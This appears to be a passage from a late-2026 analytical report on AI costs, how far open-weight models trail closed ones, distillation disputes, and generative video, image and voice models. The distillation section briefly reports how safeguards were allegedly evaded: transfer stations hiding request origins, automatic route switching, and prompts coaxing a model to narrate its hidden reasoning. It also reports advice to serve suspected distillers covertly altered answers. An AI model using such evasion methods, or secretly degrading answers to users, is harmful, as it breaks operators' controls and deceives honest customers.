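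The warning rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A full run of the Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher, The Decoder reported. But the next Opus model soon reversed most of that cost increase. Opus 5 scored 61 points at $2.03 per task, against 60 points at $2.75 for Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 points at $1.54. Longer knowledge-work tasks cost $17.79 each with Opus 5 and $22.30 with Fable 5, according to The Decoder.

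### What the last points of quality cost

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model priced at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks that came from its own businesses and had been kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.41 each, and Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon said Ergo did the work at a tenth of Opus's cost, which puts Opus at about $14.10 a task.

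For 100 tasks, Ergo costs $141 and completes about 65, while Opus costs $1,410 and completes about 85. Each completed task costs $2.16 with Ergo and $16.53 with Opus. The 20 or so extra tasks that Opus completes add $1,269, or about $64 each, which is 30 times Ergo's cost per completed task.

A buyer can do better by trying Ergo first and sending only its failures to Opus. That would complete at least as many tasks as Opus alone, and would cost about $630 if the failures cost no more than average to attempt again. This only works if the buyer has a cheap way to tell which results are wrong.

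The Rundown AI points out that retries and human review reduce the saving. Suppose a person checks every result at a cost of h dollars, and a model costs c dollars per attempt and succeeds with probability p. Then

cost per accepted result = (c + h) / p

When h is $10, an accepted result costs about $17 from Ergo and $28 from Opus. When h is $100, it costs $155 from Ergo and $134 from Opus. The two costs are equal when h is about $40. Above that, an accepted result is cheaper from Opus, even though the model itself costs ten times as much.

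The same calculation applies to a criminal, with h as the loss from a failed attempt. Someone who sends thousands of fraudulent messages loses almost nothing when one fails, so the cheaper model is clearly the better choice. An intruder whose clumsy attempt alerts the victim loses much more and has reason to want the better model. AISI's comparison of V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 per solved task did not include this loss, because it covered only tasks that both models always solved.

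The quality gap depends heavily on the test. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2%, slightly above Opus 5.5. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, it scored 20.5%, against 60.1% for Opus 5.5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.2. Fogelson and colleagues would predict this pattern, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. A lower price per attempt doesn't help if the model can't finish the task at all.

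The cost gap varies too. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien gave Ergo and Opus 5.5 the same podcast transcript to turn into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between 21 and 35 cents and Opus cost $1.04, which is three to five times as much rather than ten. Opus also returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20. This is only one job, but the test wasn't run by a company selling a model.

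Amazon's figures fit the wider evidence on how fast a fixed level of quality gets cheaper. Ergo beat Opus 4.8 on Amazon's software tasks by 65.4% to 40.8%. Opus 4.8's average price in June was $10 per million tokens, and Ergo's is $1.50. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Amazon executive Peter DeSantis, who conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models but said it was better than the best from a few months before.

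### What it costs to produce a frontier model

Training costs vary even more than prices. Du gives $340 million for GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, a ratio of 63 to 1. American and Chinese developers paid about the same for each calculation, but training GPT-4.5 took 115 times as many. Du attributes DeepSeek's lower number to its design, which activates only a small part of the network for each token. But the two models were not equally good, so the ratio reflects differences in ambition as well as efficiency. Figures for a single training run also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the chips a company must own before it starts.

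No comparable figure exists for the models of late 2026. If spending had kept tripling each year, as Korinek and Vipra found for earlier models, a successor to GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1 billion by early 2026 and over $2 billion by the end of the year. Both figures are higher than the hundreds of millions given in the *International AI Safety Report*.

A high training cost does not by itself explain a high price. If running the models had cost nothing, OpenAI would have needed to sell 3.6 trillion tokens at GPT-4.5's average price to recover the $340 million training cost. DeepSeek would have needed to sell 11 trillion V3 tokens, at 48 cents per million, to recover its $5.4 million.

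Developers also have to buy the computers that serve their customers. Tunguz links the price rises of early 2026 to record capital spending, arguing that companies cut prices when cash is plentiful and raise them when it is tight. Anthropic's price cut in November doesn't fit that account well. The number of agents that the same hardware can run depends heavily on the model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* cites an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones.

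Whether followers can afford to keep up depends on who earns the money. The fall in Du's index of market concentration suggests that income is spreading. But the index uses market shares estimated from indirect evidence, including 13% for DeepSeek, because sales volumes weren't available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI companies together earned only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

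Both figures could be right if the shares mainly reflect use. A company that handles 13% of all tokens at a tenth of its rivals' prices earns about 1.5% of the revenue. The market is probably more concentrated by revenue, which helps pay for the next training run, than the index suggests.

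## How far open-weight language models trail closed ones

OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models, but most estimates made in 2026 put their models only two to eight months ahead. The estimates vary partly because researchers count the lag differently and partly because they use different tests.

### How the main estimates count

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and best open-weight scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, at each date since January 2023. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (reported as three in the headline), with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI counted scores within the margin of error as matches, so it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The gap varied widely over the period.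 In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of four months is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier had been no better. To allow for noise, it recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Kimi probably counts as having matched Gemini under the generous 5% rule, but not under the stricter one, which requires a higher score and lengthens the average lag to six months.

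Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag at launch as the number of days from when a closed model on general sale first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that Epoch AI has also used.

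*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag in the same way but on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and includes only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 that June.

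In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) asked how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each new "era". They ran most of the tests themselves and changed the tests from era to era. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and DeepSeek's updated R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

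The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

| Estimate | Scale | What it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | Average distance between the two curves | 3.5 months |
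| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI | Daily average | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | Age of the closest US model | 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | Lag at launch | 2.2 to 3.4 months for recent leaders |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Four tests of agents | Time to match the era's first models | 4.8 to 6 months |
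| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Lag at launch | 2 to 6 months |

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the sawtooth

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, was the first closed model on general sale to reach 337 on the Progress Index. Moonshot matched that score with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale through its own service on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November and released them that day, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

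By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly.

The drops can be large. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no better open-weight model appeared before K3.1 Pro, the lag had grown to about 194 days by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day. The average over those 14 weeks was about 145 days. Lags at launch look shorter than Epoch AI's daily averages partly because they are measured when the lag is at its lowest.

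New closed models affect the level gap instead. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, with a score of 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 31 points behind the best closed model, but its lag was still measured from 1 September, when closed models reached its score of 337. Similar lengths of time can also correspond to very different score gaps. Closed models reached Ergo's score of 323 on 9 June, 84 days before they reached Kimi's, but the two scores differ by only 14 points. Kimi's 93-day lag in December corresponded to a gap more than twice as large.

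All of these figures measure past lags. Open-weight models took 64 days to match Fable 5.1's score, but nobody knows how long they will take to match Fable 5.2's. Defenders need to know that future lag to tell how long they have to prepare, and past lags are only a guide to it.

### Public tests, private tests and the choice of skills

Estimates made within weeks of DeepSeek V4 Pro's release put it two months behind closed models by DeepSeek's own account, 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, and eight months behind in CAISI's tests.

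In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on two non-public tests than on two public ones. On the public GPQA Diamond science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the non-public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. Over the whole suite, GPT-5.5 had well over ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

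A developer can train a model for a public test without copying the answers, by building thousands of similar practice tasks. The model's score then rises faster than its underlying skill. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, and lists this as one reason its estimate of the gap may be too low. It also relies on scores reported by developers for some of the older tests in its index.

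Scores from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, show the same contrast on a larger scale. The lag on each benchmark is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. In mid-2026 the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

Some of that difference may have causes other than training for the test. Private tests tend to cover different skills, such as long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles, and open-weight models may be weaker at those. Several public tests are so easy for current models that even a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips and first reproduced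 DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result, so a faulty set-up is unlikely. It also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. Eight months is therefore a credible figure for the skills CAISI tested, but hacking makes up a fifth of the total, and another tester could reasonably give it less weight.

The way the Intelligence Index weights its four categories affects a model's total even when nobody is training for the test. Raschka lists the category scores for Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from France: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. With equal weights the total is 26. It would be 31 if knowledge work counted for half and the other three categories split the rest equally, or 22 if science counted for half instead.

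Scoring old models on newer tests can also change a model's measured lag by months. The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek V3 depends on scoring old models with the hard tests of 2026, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* warns that rankings near the bottom of that scale are noisy. On Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, closed models first passed V3's level only three and a half months before its release.

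Assessments of Kimi K3 in July 2026 were just as mixed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, second on another index, and first in a ranking of website coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as a shock to American officials who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledged that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the frontier at hacking.

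Cloutier and colleagues reported that K3 may score above Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real jobs. One firm's preference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the private tests, so public scores probably make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

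### Models that nobody outside can test

No public index includes unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that Fable 5 went on sale 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days, which was 289 days, or nine and a half months, after the estimated end of training.

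That overstates the correction, because Amazon must also have had Ergo before it published the weights. The difference between the two delays biases the lag. Closed developers have safety and commercial reasons to hold a model back, so the usual estimates are probably too low, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Unreleased models are irrelevant to a comparison of what the public can get, since an ordinary offender cannot use them either. But they should be included in an estimate of how much capability a few companies control.

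### Distillation

Trailing developers may keep the lag short through distillation, in which they send a stronger model (the "teacher") many requests and train their own model (the "student") to give similar answers. For example, a company that wants its model to repair software could pay programmers to write thousands of worked repairs, or it could generate them with the teacher, test each one, and train the student only on those that work. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable, because a student that learns how to break a problem into steps can apply the method to new problems. Most developers of closed models therefore hide the full reasoning.

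According to the American law and policy journal Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If we guess that the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, the total was 32 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-72B model on 18 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many. Distillation (training on another model's answers) on this scale cannot replace the first stage of training, for which a developer still needs its own data and chips. But it could supply much of the second stage, and at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8, the answers would cost only $800,000.

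The US government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies accept that distillation in general is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale, the breach of the American companies' terms, and the methods. These allegedly include resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from, and software that automatically switches routes when one is blocked.

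According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies allege that some requests tried to get around the hiding of a model's real reasoning by asking it to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. They also say that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of distilled data. They say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. Among other measures, they recommend that American companies quietly give suspected distillers altered answers. The Next Web objects that an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

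China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, pointed out that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The reply does not address the alleged fake accounts. Distilling a model whose weights are public also differs from evading a ban on a closed one.

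Whether the companies broke the rules is separate from how much distillation helped them. Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI is one of the alleged victims. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect is overstated and expects it to shrink as training methods change.

The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the sceptics some support. Moonshot had it on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, which left little time to collect answers from that model, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have trained on answers from older closed models, but that alone would not easily produce a model that beats them. A fast turnaround may still be possible. The agencies allege that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and OpenAI had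 released GPT-5.5 only in late April.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weakness at hacking fits the allegations that it was distilled from closed models. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples of hacking to learn from. But K3 would be similarly uneven if its developer had instead trained harder for popular public benchmarks, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

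A better test would be whether the lag grows when distillation gets harder. In April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios predicted that distilled abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The lag has not grown so far. K3.1 Pro came out after the September advisory and was closer to the frontier at launch than K3 had been. It is too early to conclude much, since Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected months before.

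### Convergence, a stable lag or renewed separation

The case for convergence rests mainly on Cloutier and colleagues, who found that the time needed to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era. That trend has three data points, and the researchers chose the models that mark the start and end of each era. Closed developers have also sped up, so the gap has not narrowed when counted in releases. They released a leading model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the era of agents. At those rates, they had time for about two more releases in the 8.5 months that open-weight developers took to match o1-preview, and nearly three in the 4.8 months it took to match Opus 4.5.

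Other trends depend heavily on where they start. The lag has shrunk by about two-thirds since December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 trailed by 9.8 months. But according to the scores from the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, less than four weeks after V3, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three and a half months to four, a change far too small to distinguish from noise.

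The evidence best fits a stable lag. By Raschka's figures, the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones at launch by 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026 and 64 in November 2026, with no clear trend. Allowing for the lag's growth between open-weight releases, open-weight models have usually been four to six months behind on general indexes, and probably nearer eight on unfamiliar or long tasks.

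Even if open-weight models stay the same amount of time behind closed ones, the capability gap widens when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points, and it has noted that 5 points once corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still holds, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could. The 2025 estimate, between 0 and 14 points, is too uncertain to show whether the gap has grown.

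The short lag also depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

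## Generated images, video and voice: quality and price

Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models for both text and video. In video, though, the best open-weight model caught up with closed rivals on one major ranking in 2026, and people can run it at home.

### From votes to preference rates

The main rankings of video models rely on people's votes because a program can't test whether a video looks good. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how one firm collects these votes. An evaluator watches two ten-second clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. The evaluator must play each clip for at least eight seconds. About one comparison in five has an obvious answer, and the firm discards every vote from a session that fails these checks.

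The firm then estimates a strength s for each model, such that model A beats model B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). The Elo score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, plus a constant. If A leads B by d points, then

share of votes for A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 57% of the time. A 100-point lead gives 64%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%.

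In the text-to-video ranking of 1 December on the voting site Arena (2026), Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash leads with 1,541 points, and MiniMax H3, the best open-weight model, has 1,456. The 85-point difference means that voters choose Google's model over H3 62% of the time. The ratio between the scores means nothing, because every score includes an arbitrary constant. H3 has about 95% of the leader's score, but if Arena added 10,000 points to every score, H3 would have 99% and would lose just as often.

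Ten-second clips can't show how well a model handles longer ones. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can make up to 30 seconds of video at once, and H3 up to 15. The prompts test changes of shot within a clip, but a film needs the same face in dozens of separate clips. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型*, a November 2026 Chinese comparison of four closed models, describes creators' complaints that a character's face changes between shots and that shop signs fill with garbled writing. The testers spent 100 yuan, about $15, on only a few clips. *T2AV-Compass*, a benchmark of 11 systems that make video with sound, found that even the strongest had persistent trouble with realistic audio, precise synchronisation and following instructions.

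Votes also leave out clips a model refuses to make. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, gives a refused task zero points. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports that H3 came first in its October image-to-video ranking with 71.46 points, ahead of Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.38 and Seedance 2.5 with 64.63. Google's and ByteDance's models lost points on tasks they could not complete because of length limits, content moderation or restrictions on showing real people. Those lost points matter more than a small difference in picture quality to anyone whose request a filter would block.

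### How close MiniMax H3 came

MiniMax released H3 on 31 July 2026. The table gives selected scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an October ranking of models that animate a still image and add sound.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | Elo | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | MiniMax | Published | July 2026 | 1140 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | Black Forest Labs | Closed | October 2026 | 1138 | $2.55 |
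| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | Closed | July 2026 | 1138 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | Closed | August 2026 | 1132 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | Closed | August 2026 | 1127 | $12.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Closed | January 2026 | 1028 | $24.00 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | Lightricks | Published | August 2026 | 984 | $7.80 |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 20 points, so the first five models are too close to rank. By late November H3 had slipped a little, scoring 1133 on a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, tied for first place with 1163. A 30-point lead means voters prefer MAGI-2 to H3 54% of the time.

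Few other open-weight models come close to H3. On Artificial Analysis' late-November text-to-video table, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 scores 1159. Pika H3 Flex, from October, scores 1124 and costs $2.10 a minute, less than half of H3's price. LTX-2.5 Fast is next with 939, so voters would choose H3 over it 78% of the time. Hyperflow H3 is second on the image-to-video table. The names suggest that both runners-up are adaptations of MiniMax's model. If so, the recent advance in open-weight video depends heavily on one company's decision to publish its model.

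The lag shows the same dependence. In June, before H3, the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was LTX-2.3 Fast. It trailed Seedance 2.0 by 235 points, enough for voters to prefer Seedance 79% of the time. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, released the previous September, also outscored LTX-2.3 Fast, so the lag was at least eight months.

Going by Arena's December scores, the first closed models to reach H3's level came out in March, so H3 was four to five months behind at launch. H3 was still the best open-weight model on 1 December, and by then the lag had grown to eight or nine months. The lag in text also grows between strong open-weight releases and then shrinks, but here fewer companies publish models that could shrink it.

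For animating still images, the measured lag depends on which month's leaderboard is used. In August, Seedance 2.0, released in March, was 7 points ahead of H3 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which again implies a lag of four to five months. In October, H3 was 19 points ahead of Seedance 2.0 and level with Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance had released on the same day as H3, so by that measure there was no lag. Both the 7-point and 19-point leads are within the margin of error, and when models are this close, a few points of noise can change the measured lag by months.

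Votes on text models also produce small gaps. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's rankings for mid-November, gives 1,527 points to the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 1,488 to the open-weight Kimi K3. At that gap, voters would prefer the leader 56% of the time, compared with 62% in text-to-video. Claude Fable 5.2 beats most rivals on difficult work but came only seventh in the text ranking. Votes on pairs of chat answers are a poor guide to which model can finish a long job, and votes on ten-second clips may hide similar differences.

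### Published weights and promised weights

Developers often announce open-weight video models months before anyone can download them. Sand.ai published the weights of a smaller MAGI-2 Preview in August, but when it announced the full MAGI-2 in November, it promised only that open-source releases would follow soon (*MAGI-2*, 2026). Black Forest Labs has also promised an open-weight version of FLUX 3 at a later date, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*.

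Counting promised weights as released can distort a measurement. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared first place in the June text-to-video ranking, and RCTV, an online guide to video tools, listed its weights as pending. The August image-to-video table still did not mark it as open-weight. Counting it as open-weight because of the promise would date the arrival of open-weight video at the frontier to April 2026 rather than July. RCTV also listed SkyReels V4 and Wan 2.7 as open source, but Artificial Analysis marked neither as open-weight in August.

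Even H3 is only partly open. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that MiniMax withheld the part that produces 2K resolution and a module that turns prompts and reference files into a structured form. People who run H3 themselves get at most 768p and have to prepare their own prompts, so their results may be worse than its ranking suggests.

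The licence also excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they apply for permission. MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to its copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios, and the others to unsettled regulation. It sells H3 worldwide through its own service because it can enforce its safeguards on that service. In the discussion below MiniMax's statement, one user pointed out that the exclusion doesn't stop people in those places from downloading the model. A developer who had made an uncensored version of LTX-2.3 asked there whether the licence would allow something similar with H3.

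### What a minute of video costs

Price and quality are barely related in video, whereas in text the strongest model on sale costs far more than most others. FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 have the same score in the October table, but Seedance costs 13 times as much. Resolution accounts for some of the difference, since FLUX 3 Max competed at 720p. Arena's leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, is also one of the cheapest good models. Its median cost is 70 cents per video, compared with 80 cents for H3 and $3.20 for the older Veo 3.1. DoNews reports that Google cut the price by 30% when it launched the model in November.

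MiniMax's service is therefore not good value for a customer who only wants good-looking clips. H3's advantages come from its published weights, which people can adapt to a particular face or style.

How much the price of a given quality has fallen depends on which seller's price you start from. Two models from January, Google's Veo 3.1 and xAI's Grok Imagine, were only 8 points apart in the August image-to-video table, but Veo cost $24 a minute and Grok $4.20. In October, the cheapest model in the ranking that was at least as good as Veo cost $2.55 a minute. That is a ninefold fall from Google's January price but a 1.6-fold one from xAI's. Some models in China cost less. DoNews gives a lowest price of 0.09 yuan a second for Vidu Q4 Preview, or about 80 cents a minute.

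Creators usually need several attempts to get a usable clip. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that xAI's early partners had little use for high quality if cost and waiting time made repeated attempts impractical. Ten seconds of video costs 80 cents with H3 and $5.69 with Seedance 2.5, so Seedance would have to produce a usable clip about seven times as often to be cheaper per usable clip. As with text, the cost of checking each attempt makes reliability more valuable. If someone spends $5 worth of time on each clip, an attempt costs $5.80 with H3 and $10.69 with Seedance, and Seedance needs to succeed only about 1.8 times as often.

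Running H3 at home means paying for a computer instead of paying per minute of video, and waiting a long time for the result. H3 has 33 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but the hosting company Atlas Cloud says about 13 billion of them need not be loaded to make a video. The necessary files total 42.5 GB, compared with 123.6 GB for the full download. That is still more than a typical gaming graphics card can hold, but a 12 GB card is enough if the software keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and moves it to the card when needed, which is slower. LTX-2.3 also runs on 12 GB cards.

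Electricity adds little to the cost. If a graphics card drawing 400 watts took an hour to make a ten-second clip, it would use 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 7 cents at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than a tenth of what MiniMax charges for a clip of the same length.

### Why OpenAI gave up Sora

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and launched a popular app for it in September 2025. Within months the company decided to close the app on 26 April 2026 and the service that other companies' software used on 24 September. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts Sora's loss at roughly $1 million a day. Daily users peaked at about a million and then fell to less than half that. With 500,000 users, a daily loss of $1 million is $2 per user, or about $60 a month, three times the price of OpenAI's standard subscription.

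One analyst estimate from late 2025 was much higher, at $15 million a day, based on a cost of about $1.30 for each ten-second clip. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than eleven for every user at the app's peak. The free allowance later reported was about five clips a day, which would cost about $6.5 million if all one million users exhausted it. The estimate covers spending, whereas the $1 million is a loss after income from subscribers, but $15 million still looks too high for a typical day.

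The cost per clip is uncertain too. If a ten-second clip costs $1.30 to make, a minute costs $7.80, but Artificial Analysis listed the standard Sora 2 at $6 a minute. Either OpenAI sold it below cost or the $1.30 estimate was too high.

The decision also depended on what else OpenAI could do with the chips. Before announcing the closure, it reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model, but the company judged the cost too high. By then Sora 2 Pro had dropped to 19th in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking. The closure effectively ended a partnership in which Disney was to license its characters and invest up to $1 billion. 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day* reports that Disney learned of the decision an hour before the public.

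Sora's failure is evidence that consumers won't pay enough for a stand-alone video app to justify a leading laboratory using its chips for video instead of coding. Other customers may still pay for frontier video. 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026) puts China's market for AI-made short dramas at over 22 billion yuan, more than $3 billion, in the first five months of 2026.

Companies that already have an audience have another way to earn money from video models. ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its editing program CapCut as OpenAI withdrew, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Investors are also covering some of the cost. DoNews reports that Kling, the video business of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, raised 19.8 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) at a valuation of about $18 billion, which was more than Kuaishou's own stock market value.

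### Images and voices on a home computer

Generating a still image takes much less computation than generating video. 智东西 explains that a 720p picture becomes nearly a thousand tokens and that a second of video contains 24 such pictures, so five seconds come to about 120,000 tokens before any sound. A video model has to keep all of these tokens consistent with one another, while an image model generates only one picture.

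Closed models held the top places for images in the February 2026 rankings in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led with 1248 points, followed by two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image with 1237 and 1233. The next company, xAI, had 1174. At these scores, voters would prefer OpenAI's model to xAI's 60% of the time, a clear but modest lead. The scores are ten months old, and newer models have probably changed the order.

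Good image generation has been possible at home for years. Z-Image-Turbo, an open-weight model that Alibaba published in late 2025, has six billion parameters and fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It makes an image in seconds, for a fraction of a cent in electricity. Google charged about 13 cents for a standard image from Gemini 3 Pro Image at its launch. At that price, 10,000 images would cost about $1,300, compared with very little on a computer the user already owns.

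Voice cloning needs even less hardware. Chatterbox, an open-weight speech model that Resemble AI published in 2025, has about half a billion parameters and can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. Its weights take roughly 1 GB at two bytes per parameter, so an ordinary gaming computer can run it easily. Closed services such as ElevenLabs have sold voice cloning for as little as about $5 a month.

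The leader in voice cloning is harder to identify because public rankings of speech models mostly compare how good preset voices sound, not how closely a copy resembles a particular person. A closed service may offer better emotional range, more languages or steadier long recordings, but these advantages may not matter in a short telephone call.

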